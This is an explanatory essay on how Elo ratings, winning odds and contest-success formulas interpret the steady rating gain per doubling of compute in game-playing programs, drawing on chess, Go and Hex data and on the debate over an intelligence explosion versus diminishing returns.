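# Exponential Compute Cost per Fixed Competitive Edge: What Log-Linear Skill Curves Imply About AI Power

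## Ratings, odds and the dispute over what the curve means

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games generally get stronger with more computing power. For many of them, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to the program's Elo rating, which chess organizations and AI researchers use to measure how well a player does against others. This pattern appears in chess programs going back to the 1950s and in recent programs that teach themselves to play. Some people take it to mean that extra intelligence brings less and less benefit, while others think it brings a steadily growing advantage over everyone else.

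*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or about 73 per doubling. Suppose a program gains 70 points per doubling and its owner wants another 700. That takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the original computing power. If the original program uses one unit of computing power, the first 70 points require one extra unit and the last 70 require 512. The owner concludes that skill becomes prohibitively expensive.

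Now suppose someone else has to use the old program to play against the improved one. A 700-point lead corresponds to odds of about 56 to 1, so the old program can expect to score around 2% of the points. Like the first person, this person has calculated correctly, but they conclude that the extra hardware gave the improved program close to total dominance.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, designed the rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. A rating means nothing on its own. The gap between two ratings carries the information, through this formula:

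expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The difference is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The expected score is the share of available points the player should collect over many games, with a win worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Two equally rated players each expect 50%. A player rated 70 points higher than the opponent expects 60%, and one rated 100 points higher expects 64%.

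The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so it gives a player rated 1,500 the same chances against one rated 1,400 as a 2,800 player has against a 2,700. Kenneth Regan, in course notes at the University at Buffalo, calls this property "additive invariance". It is an assumption about how skill works, and it lets one number per player replace a table of every pairing.

In practice the calculation runs the other way, from results to ratings. A chess federation raises a player's rating when they score better than the formula predicted and lowers it when they score worse. Researchers who study programs usually play them against one another and then find the ratings that best fit the results. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) did this with 1,326 versions of a Connect Four program.

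The units are a convention. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes the scale in its rating regulations as "an arbitrary one", and its official conversion table differs slightly from the formula above, giving 92% for a 400-point lead where the formula gives 91%. The zero is also arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no predictions. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400 in any useful sense.

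### Odds and playing strength

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A player with a two-thirds chance of winning has odds of 2 to 1, since wins should come twice as often as losses. Odds and probabilities carry the same information, but the Elo formula becomes much simpler in odds:

odds = 10^(difference/400)

| Rating lead | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
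| 70 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

When rating gaps add, the corresponding odds multiply. If Anna leads Ben by 400 points and Ben leads Carl by 400, then Anna leads Carl by 800. Anna's odds against Ben and Ben's odds against Carl are each 10 to 1, so Anna's odds against Carl are 10 times 10, or 100 to 1.

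In the middle column of the table, equal steps in rating add less and less to the expected score. The first 400 rating points raise it by 41 percentage points, from 50% to 91%, and the next 400 add only 8. A further 400 would add less than one, although the odds would rise from 100:1 to 1,000:1. The gains shrink because the expected score cannot exceed 100%. The formula sets no maximum for the odds, though a particular game may impose one.

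The multiplying comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor a positive number, here called playing strength. A player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so the odds between them are the ratio of the two strengths. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an analogy they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds as many lottery tickets as they have strength, and one random draw decides the game. A player with 30 tickets wins 60% of the time against a player with 20, the same chance as a program with a 70-point lead.

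In Neumann and Gros's formulation, an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of playing strength. Because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, multiplying strength by ten always adds 400 points, and doubling it adds about 120.

Strength allows the kind of statement that ratings do not. It has a true zero, the level of a player who holds no tickets and loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes this point about doubling to explain why winning odds can serve as a proper measuring scale for games.

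Game results cannot show whether Elo or an exponential version of it is the right scale. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this clear in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, by imagining an alternative system called "ExpElo". It raises a fixed number to the power of each player's Elo rating, which makes it equivalent to playing strength. The two systems make identical predictions about every game, but if a program's Elo rating rises linearly over the years, its ExpElo rating grows exponentially.

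### What odds mean when many games are drawn

Draws complicate the word "odds". The Elo formula predicts points, and a draw earns each player half a point. An expected score of 60% therefore fits both a player who wins 60 games in a hundred and loses 40, and a player who wins 20, draws 80 and never loses. The ratio of wins to losses is 1.5 to 1 for the first player and infinite for the second, but the formula treats them alike because each collects 60 points to the opponent's 40.

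In a game with many draws, "odds of 1.5 to 1" means a ratio of expected scores, which is why Regan prefers "points expectation" to "win probability". The distinction matters most in chess between very strong programs, where draws are common, and disappears in a game such as Hex, which cannot end in a draw.

### Training compute and thinking-time compute

Compute is the amount of computation used to do something. Researchers usually measure it by counting elementary arithmetic operations, though for chess programs they sometimes count the positions a program examines. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could examine 200 million positions per second.

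That was thinking-time compute, the computation a finished system spends choosing each move or answer. Deep Blue's builders made it stronger by having it examine more positions before each move. Many later programs also depend heavily on training compute, the computation used to create a system before it is put to use. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained programs of this type to play Hex and measured how their ratings rose with training compute.

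In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compares the choice to that of an employer who wants better work. More training compute is like giving staff more years of education, and more thinking-time compute is like giving them longer for each task. (AI researchers often call the latter "inference compute" or "test-time compute".)

Training and inference compute differ in when the computation happens, though the work itself can look much the same. A program that learns a game by playing against itself has to search for a good move before each practice move. Neumann and Gros count all of this self-play, including the search, as training compute.

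A developer pays for training once and can then copy the result, but thinking time uses computation at every move, for every copy. A competitor who obtains a trained program avoids the cost of training it but still has to supply the hardware to run it. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a shift in spending from training to running systems may profoundly affect how governments can oversee AI, and that the effects depend on whether developers use the extra computation to serve customers or to train further systems.

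A rating gain per doubling should therefore be reported with what was doubled, thinking time or training. Evidence that doubling thinking time adds 70 points is not evidence that doubling training does, or vice versa.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplying by the same factor rather than adding the same amount, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Charts of playing skill against compute nearly always put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, partly because its range is so large. Among the chess programs that Thompson and colleagues studied, compute varies by a factor of about a hundred million.

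Drawn this way, the 70-point program's progress is a straight line. The curve is called log-linear because skill rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a constant factor. On ordinary axes, the same curve would climb quickly and then gradually flatten. The program's total gain is 70 points at 2 units of compute, 140 at 4 and 210 at 8, but it doesn't reach 700 until 1,024 units.

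The straight line can mislead readers who are used to charts like those of Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Those charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means that the result grows exponentially. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, the cost grows exponentially, and each equal gain in the result multiplies it. Ord, writing in Forethought about charts of language models' scores on mathematics tests and puzzles, warns that the linear look of such a trend makes it seem more impressive than it is.

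Elo ratings add a twist that percentage scores on a test do not have, because a rating is already a logarithm. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, fits a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute for exactly this reason, where researchers working with other measures would normally fit a power law. (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses simulated two-player contests to give Elo ratings even to systems that act alone.)

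The line stays straight if we plot playing strength on a logarithmic axis instead of rating, but it then shows that multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies strength by a fixed factor. For the program that gains 70 rating points per doubling of compute, each doubling multiplies strength by about 1.5. Strength is therefore proportional to compute raised to a power, called the compute exponent, which is about 0.58 for this program.

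### Two readings of one line

Skeptics read the line as a case of diminishing returns, in which each added unit of input yields less output than the last. In the Princeton CITP post that preceded his discussion of ExpElo, Felten wrote that exponential growth in hardware and algorithms had brought "merely linear improvement" in chess. If other kinds of intelligence follow the same pattern, each new step in ability will require a multiple of the resources the last one took, and progress will slow unless resources keep growing exponentially.

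The opposing reading focuses on the odds of beating a rival. Equal rating steps multiply those odds, so a competitor that keeps doubling its compute while its rival's stays fixed improves its odds by the same factor every time. The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages on a task can have large consequences in competition, as when a fraction of a second decides a race.

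On the 70-point curve, a company or government with a thousand times the compute of its nearest rival has a lead of about 700 points. How much power that lead gives depends on which reading fits the contests that matter. If the value of skill rises in proportion to the rating, the lead is a modest return on an enormous outlay, and poorer rivals may remain useful alternatives or serious opponents. If value follows the odds of winning, the leader could win almost every time. Fogelson and colleagues argue that where unbounded performance is valuable, those who can keep paying for exponentially more compute can entrench their position, whereas bounded performance eventually comes within reach of many.

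An AI system might also be more skilled for reasons unrelated to hardware, such as a better algorithm. The high cost of each doubling would then explain little of its lead, but we would still need to know how much a given lead in skill is worth. In chess, the odds are a good measure of this, since being good at the game largely means beating other players. The *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* post expresses doubt that this applies to most other work. A model that outscores another on a programming test 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

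## The mathematics of a constant rating gain per doubling

A program that gains 70 rating points with each doubling of compute has a compute exponent of about 0.58. The algebra that gives this number also converts any constant gain per doubling into a rule for the odds between two competitors with different amounts of compute.

### From rating points to a power law

Take two copies of the same program that differ only in their compute. Each doubling of compute adds d points to the rating. The number of doublings between the two copies is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their compute, so

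rating lead = d × log₂(own compute / rival's compute)

Eight times the compute is three doublings, for example, and gives a lead of 3d. The Elo formula converts a lead into odds by dividing it by 400 and raising 10 to the result:

odds = 10^(d × log₂(own compute / rival's compute) / 400)

This looks worse than it is, because it mixes two kinds of logarithm. A base-2 logarithm equals the base-10 logarithm divided by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.301. After that substitution the exponent is d/(400 × log₁₀ 2) times the base-10 logarithm of the compute ratio. Raising 10 to the base-10 logarithm of a number gives back the number, so the logarithms disappear:

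odds = (own compute / rival's compute)^α, with α = d/(400 × log₁₀ 2), or about d/120

For the program that gains 70 points per doubling, α is 70 divided by 120, or 0.58, so a 1,024-fold increase in compute again gives odds of about 56 to 1.

Neumann and Gros made this link explicit in 2022. They measured the gain per tenfold increase in compute instead of per doubling, so the exponent is just that gain divided by 400. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase among chess programs, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. Neumann and Gros noted that researchers had sometimes overlooked the power law because it appears as a straight line on Elo charts.

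Only the ratio of the two amounts of compute enters the formula. A competitor with 20 units against a rival's 10 has the same odds as one with 2,000 against 1,000, and if both double their compute, their odds stay the same. A fixed lead in units therefore matters less as the totals grow. A lead of ten units means having twice the compute of a rival with 10, but only 1% more than a rival with 1,000.

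Economists have used the same formula for decades and call it a contest success function. Each side puts in some resource, and one side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its input to the other's, raised to a power. This version is named after Gordon Tullock, who applied it to competition for political favors. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, extended the idea to wars, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry.

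Hirshleifer's purpose was to compare this with a rival formula in which the difference between the inputs matters and their ratio does not. Under the rival formula, each additional unit of resources multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting point. If compute worked that way, a program's rating would climb in a straight line against compute itself, and every doubling would add more points than the last. A log-linear curve is thus evidence for the ratio formula over the range where the line is straight. (Elo's own formula is a case of the difference version, with ratings as the inputs. Taking the logarithm of compute turns one formula into the other.)

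### What an edge costs

By the same formula, to reach given odds of beating an initially equal rival, a competitor must multiply its compute by those odds raised to the power 1/α.

| Rating points per doubling (d) | Compute exponent (α) | Compute factor to double the odds | Compute factor for 10 to 1 | Compute factor for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 16 | about 10,000 | about 107 million |
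| 70 | 0.58 | 3.3 | 52 | about 2,800 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | about 100 |
| 150 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 6 | 40 |

The factors for 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 assume that both sides start with equal compute. Apart from rounding, each factor for 100 to 1 is the square of the one for 10 to 1, because each tenfold increase in the odds requires multiplying compute by the same factor. At 70 points per doubling, odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about 145,000 times the rival's compute.

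The compute a competitor needs grows exponentially with its rating, but only as a power of its odds of winning. The exponent is roughly four at 30 points per doubling, somewhat less than two at 70, and about one at 120. Ten times better odds therefore require roughly 10,000 times the compute at 30 points per doubling, but at most about ten times at 120 points or more.

The compute needed is also very sensitive to the slope of the line, so even a slope that looks well measured on a chart can leave a good deal of doubt about how much compute dominance would take. Someone who measures 70 points per doubling when the true figure is 60 will expect to need 52 times the compute for odds of 10 to 1, but will actually need about 100 times. For odds of 100 to 1, the estimate will be too low by nearly a factor of four.

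The formula can also cover competitors who use their resources unequally well. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the economic literature by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), describes a version that gives each contestant a multiplier, so that one can be the favorite even when both make the same effort. Suppose a rival has a better algorithm and wins at odds of 2 to 1 when compute is equal. To make the match even, the other side must multiply its compute by the factor that doubles the odds, which is 16 at 30 points per doubling but only 1.7 at 150. A low exponent makes it hard to use extra hardware either to dominate or to make up for a worse algorithm.

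### Three answers about diminishing returns

Whether returns to compute diminish depends on how the return is measured. In the following table, a rival's compute stays at one unit while the other side's increases, first for a program that gains 70 rating points per doubling and then for one that gains 150. "Win rate" means expected score.

| Own compute (rival has 1) | Lead at 70 per doubling | Odds | Win rate | Lead at 150 per doubling | Odds | Win rate |
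|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 150 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 4 | 140 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 8 | 210 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 450 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 16 | 280 | 5.0 to 1 | 83% | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

On any log-linear curve, each extra unit of compute adds fewer rating points than the one before. On a curve that gains 70 points per doubling, the second unit of compute adds 70 points, the third adds 41 and the fourth adds 29. An extra unit adds about a tenth as many points for a program with ten times the compute. A steeper line raises all of these gains in the same proportion. Returns diminish this way even for a program that needs only six times its rival's compute to win at 10 to 1, so diminishing returns alone do not show that compute gives little advantage.

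Each extra unit of compute adds less to the odds of winning than the one before if the exponent α is below 1, the same amount if α is exactly 1, and more if α is above 1. The exponent equals 1 when each doubling gains about 120 points, the rating lead that corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. Sixteen times the compute then gives odds of 16 to 1. At 70 points per doubling, the second unit of compute adds 0.50 to the odds, the third 0.40 and the fourth 0.35. At 150 points per doubling, the second unit adds 1.4, the third 1.6 and the fourth 1.7.

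*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "poor-rewarding" when the exponent α is below 1 and "rich-rewarding" when it is above 1. In a two-player contest, a side with two-thirds of the compute wins 60% of the time when α is 0.58, 67% when it is 1, and 70% when it is 1.25. The richer side's win rate is therefore lower than its share of compute when α is below 1 and higher when α is above 1.

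**Win rate.** Against a fixed rival, the win rate must flatten in the end because it cannot pass 100%. If α is 1 or less, it flattens from the very first unit. If α is above 1, each added unit of compute at first raises the win rate by more than the last one did. Hirshleifer worked out where this stops. A small addition to compute changes the win rate p in proportion to

α × p × (1 − p) / compute

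While p is small, the numerator can grow faster than the compute in the denominator. Setting the rate of change of this expression to zero gives the turning point:

p = (α − 1) / (2α)

For α = 1.25 this win rate is 10%, which a competitor reaches with about 17% of its rival's compute. Gains accelerate only slightly before that point. Going from no compute to 5% of the rival's raises the win rate by 2.3 percentage points, and the next three 5-point steps add 3.0, 3.2 and 3.3 points. After that the gains start to shrink.

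The turning point stays below 50% however large α is. A competitor that wins half its games has passed it, so each extra unit of compute raises its win rate by less than the one before. Hirshleifer considered this a weakness of the ratio formula in military settings, because he thought an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He preferred the difference formula partly because its turning point falls exactly where the two sides are equal.

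All this can be hard to see on a logarithmic axis. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the win rate always follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%, whether α is 0.25 or 2.5. In an even match, 1% more compute raises the win rate by about α/4 percentage points, or 0.15 points when α is 0.58, and anywhere else on the curve it raises it by less. On the lower half of the S, each doubling adds more to the win rate than the last. But for any α of 1 or less, returns still diminish per unit of compute, which is closer to what a buyer pays for.

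### A lottery that gives an exponent of 1

The algebra assumes a constant gain per doubling. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a toy model that may explain why a program would have one. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10, all from the same source. Each of the 30 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player has the highest number with probability 20/30. The odds are 2 to 1, which is the ratio of compute, and the odds equal that ratio for any other pair of players too. This makes α exactly 1. The earlier picture treated playing strength as lottery tickets, and Christiano's model adds the claim that the number of tickets is proportional to compute.

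The argument holds whether the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or cluster around an average, as long as two draws never tie. This makes the model attractive, because very different games could follow the same simple law if choosing a strategy resembles picking the best of many independent attempts. Jones suggested that a Hex program might have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the program with the better pick would win. He added that, on his evidence, the match between the model and his results could only count as "serendipity".

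Economists had already reached the same result by a different route. Jia and colleagues describe an innovation tournament that Baye and Hoppe analyzed in 2003, building on earlier work by Fullerton and McAfee. Each firm pays for a number of experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea receives a patent. A firm's chance of getting the patent equals its share of all the experiments, as in Christiano's lottery, but with research spending in place of compute.

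The lottery fits the Hex results less closely than Jones's summary suggests. Jones wrote that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time, as the lottery predicts. But his fitted line rises by 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, which implies an exponent of 1.25 and a 70% win rate with twice the compute. Neumann and Gros pointed out the discrepancy and put the exponent at about 1.3. The difference is small after one doubling, but with a hundred times the compute, the lottery gives odds of 100 to 1 and an exponent of 1.25 gives odds of more than 300 to 1.

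The model needs an extra assumption to produce an exponent other than 1. If a program with twice the compute gets only 1.5 times as many useful draws, perhaps because much of the extra search repeats what it has already tried, then α is 0.58. Exponents above 1 are harder to explain this way, because doubling compute would have to more than double the number of draws or make the draws better.

Two other models in the survey by Jia and colleagues lead to different exponents. One is a patent race, in which a fixed prize goes to the first firm to make a discovery. If a firm's chance of success at each moment rises as a power of its spending, and the firms care almost as much about future rewards as present ones, one firm's odds of beating another equal the ratio of their spending raised to that power. The result covers powers up to 1, so it describes firms whose research speeds up less with each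 additional dollar.

The other model multiplies each contestant's effort by a random amount of luck and awards the prize to the larger product. Luck matters less as the exponent rises. With an exponent near zero, the outcome is nearly a coin flip regardless of effort, and as the exponent grows without limit, the side with the greater effort becomes certain to win. A low α might therefore mean that compute adds little skill or that the contest leaves a lot to chance, and we can't tell which from game results alone.

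The lottery also lacks a ceiling. Connect Four has a perfect strategy, and once both players have found it, more compute is useless. A ceiling could be added to the model by letting draws tie at a highest possible value. If one draw in a thousand were perfect, a player with 10,000 draws would almost certainly have a perfect one, and doubling its compute would not help. But then the odds would no longer follow the compute ratio, and the straight line would bend as players approached perfection.

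Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for a different explanation in the positions that arise during play. They studied programs that play the board games Connect Four and Pentago and are trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method. A few positions appeared constantly and an enormous number appeared very rarely. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies in a language do. When positions are ranked from most to least common, a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Much of this pattern comes from the rules of the games. Every game starts from the same board and then branches, so even random play produces something similar.

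A theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues explains why such a pattern might matter. It assumes that a neural network learns separate skills in order of how often they come up. A larger network learns everything a smaller one does plus some rarer skills, so errors fall along a power law as networks grow. In line with this, the board-game programs were most accurate on the most common positions, even though those positions are the hardest to evaluate by calculation.

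In this account, greater resources let a program handle rarer situations, whereas in the lottery they give it more attempts at the same task. The evidence for the frequency account is more direct. Neumann and Gros changed how randomly their Connect Four programs chose moves, and found that the distribution of positions and the exponent for network size changed together. But the relation was not the straight line that the theory predicts for language models. They also acknowledged that nobody yet has a full model leading from the frequency of positions to Elo ratings. The lottery does derive the odds of winning, but it doesn't explain how programs learn, as the frequency account does.

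### What the algebra leaves open

The formula holds for any value of α, so α has to be measured, separately for training compute and thinking-time compute. Experiments have found values both above and below 1. Even careful measurements depend on the test conditions. Neumann and Gros (2022) had to add some randomness to the choice of moves, because otherwise two programs would have played the same game repeatedly. They kept the amount small because more randomness would have shrunk the rating differences and therefore the exponent.

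The formula also does not determine how far the line extends. The compute figure for odds of 100 to 1 holds only if 800 rating points are left to gain. If perfect play is only 300 points above the current program, no amount of compute can raise the odds of beating it above 5.6 to 1. At the low end, Jones's Hex programs played no better than at random until they had a minimum amount of training, so doubling compute below that level did not improve their play.

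A line can even turn downward before it reaches perfect play. In checkers and the African board game Oware, Neumann and Gros found that ratings rose steadily with the size of the neural network up to a point and then fell. A forecast based on the smaller networks would have missed the decline. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the declining ones still had room to improve. The largest networks had become better at endgame positions, most of which hardly mattered, and worse at openings.

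Which of the three quantities matters depends on the prize. Hirshleifer let his formula's output stand for either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of a divided one. In both cases, a side's direct payoff follows the win rate. The odds matter more when a side repeatedly faces a small chance of losing, as in a long series of contests. Other prizes depend partly on a fixed level of performance. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models competitions in which a contestant must outperform rivals and meet a set standard, so even the best entry can go unrewarded.

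Two people can also care about different quantities in the same contest. In the innovation tournament, a firm that runs 20 experiments against a rival's 10 has 2 to 1 odds of getting the patent, and running 20 more would double those odds. The public, which will use the winning design, cares about how good it is. If the quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 20 extra experiments would raise the expected quality of the winning design from 0.968 (the best of 30) to 0.980 (the best of 50), an improvement of about 1%.

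## The historical record and the argument from diminishing returns

Skeptics of rapid AI progress often appeal to historical data, and the fullest collection comes from Thompson and colleagues. They studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and in each field fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold rise in computing power | Variation explained |
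|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Average error of temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | −0.30 to −0.36°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | Similarity of predicted to real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

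For chess, computing power means the number of positions a program examined per second. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and then, when programs had become too strong for human opponents, from the World Computer Chess Championship. For Go, computing power means arithmetic operations per second, and the researchers inferred each program's rating from the rank of its human opponents and the handicap it received. This measure leaves out how long a program trained, so the Go slope is weak evidence about the effect of training compute. For weather, computing power means the total computing capacity of the US agency NOAA. The agency's average error for forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

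The last two rows are much weaker evidence. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough detail to estimate the computing power used. For oil, the researchers had planned to cover four companies but kept only BP, because two had too little data and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. The BP result also depends on first correcting for a decline of 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out, which pushes some success rates above 100%.

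Thompson and colleagues conclude from the last column of the table that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. In this statistical sense, "explains" refers to the share of the variation in performance that disappears once we know each system's computing power, which is not necessarily the share that computing power caused. The remaining variation can still be large. Go programs typically fall about 395 points from the fitted line, and a gap that size gives the stronger of two programs on the same hardware odds of nearly 10 to 1.

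### Hardware and software improved together

Between 1957 and 2019, chess programmers got faster machines and wrote better programs. Both improved steadily, so anyone who compares ratings with computing power alone will credit the hardware with the gains from software that improved alongside it.

Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power adds 150 points by itself. In the chess data, such an increase took about seven years. If better programming added another 90 points over the same period, the fitted line would show 240 points per tenfold increase and a compute exponent of 0.6, when the true exponent was 0.375. A competitor who relied on the line would expect to need about 45 times a rival's computing power for odds of 10 to 1, but would need about 460 times.

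Measuring computing power in positions per second makes it even harder to separate hardware progress from software progress. Efficient code examines more positions on the same chip, so some software progress is counted as computing power. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero spend more computation on each position and examine fewer of them, so the measure understates the power of their hardware.

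Thompson and colleagues tried to deal with the shared trend by comparing changes between successive observations instead of levels. The Go slope held up fairly well, at 209 points per tenfold increase. The chess slope fell to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. This is a demanding test, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, and the low figure could be mostly noise. The choice of slope changes how much of the progress in chess can be attributed to computing power. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average while their computing power grew 38% a year. Computing power accounts for about 34 of those points if the slope is 242 points per tenfold increase, but only 13 if it is 93.

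The evidence of cause and effect comes mainly from the engineers in each field. NOAA, for instance, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve it. Organizations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that computing power improves results, but they can't be used to estimate the slope of the relationship.

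In one set of protein-folding tests, researchers at the Rosetta@home project held the method fixed and varied only how many candidate structures they computed for each protein. In the regression table in Thompson and colleagues' appendix, the gain is 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100 per tenfold increase. (The accompanying text gives 3% to 8%, which looks like a misplaced decimal.) If the table is right, most of the 6.7-point gain in the historical data came from methods that improved along with the hardware.

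A comparison of two chess programs also suggests that software mattered a great deal. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, with Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on a desktop processor doing 2.4 billion. At the 242-point slope, a program with a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power should have been about 170 points weaker, but Deep Rybka 3 was 500 points stronger. The comparison is unfair to Deep Blue's software because Deep Blue relied on 480 specialized chess processors, and a count of floating-point operations largely misses their work. Controlled tests that run the same program at different speeds avoid these problems.

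### The skeptical argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. Those machines would design still better ones, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Felten used chess to question the word "unquestionably". In his Princeton CITP post, which charts more than 30 years of chess ratings, he asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Each generation of machines might be far more intelligent than the last but only slightly better at designing its successor. He did not claim to know this, but he found it very plausible, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

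There is reason to expect this pattern beyond chess. A chess program looks ahead, and the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. With ten options at each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each extra move therefore multiplies the computation required by a constant factor. Many other problems, perhaps including finding a better design for an AI system, involve searching through possibilities that multiply in the same way.

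Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this position the "intelligence fizzle", though he himself thinks an explosion is likely. In his account of the fizzle, a system that invests an amount of mental work w in improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000 units, the first round returns about 6.9 units, and reinvesting them makes the next return barely any larger, so the system improves by less than 1% a round. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and might not be worth the cost of running them.

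The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest version of the skeptical case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" makes sense and that machines could reach the human level, but he disputes that intelligence would grow as fast as an explosion requires. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Believers usually expect much faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

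Thorstad uses the five fields as evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. He also argues from the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

Two of his other arguments do not depend on how anyone measures chess skill. The first is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so that only an enormous increase in labor and capital kept Moore's Law going. The second is that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process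 becomes at most ten times faster.

The skeptics can also point out that the growth in computing power was affordable mainly because chips kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997, then fell even as ratings kept rising. If chips stop getting cheaper, each further step in performance will multiply the dollar cost as well as the computation required.

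### Choosing a scale for skill

In a follow-up post for Princeton's CITP, Felten answered readers who thought that a linear rise in Elo ratings was really an exponential rise in quality. He granted that his "ExpElo" scale would show exponential growth, but he still considered Elo the natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation's player classes, such as expert and master, are spaced 200 points apart.

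This shows that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that a 200-point gain has the same effect everywhere on the scale, whether on winning prizes or designing computers. One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only put players in order, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess" but that other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images a system mislabels. Liedes's point is a little too strong, because results also give the odds of one player beating another. But Felten's concession greatly weakens the chess chart as evidence, because the straightness of its line means very little without a natural scale.

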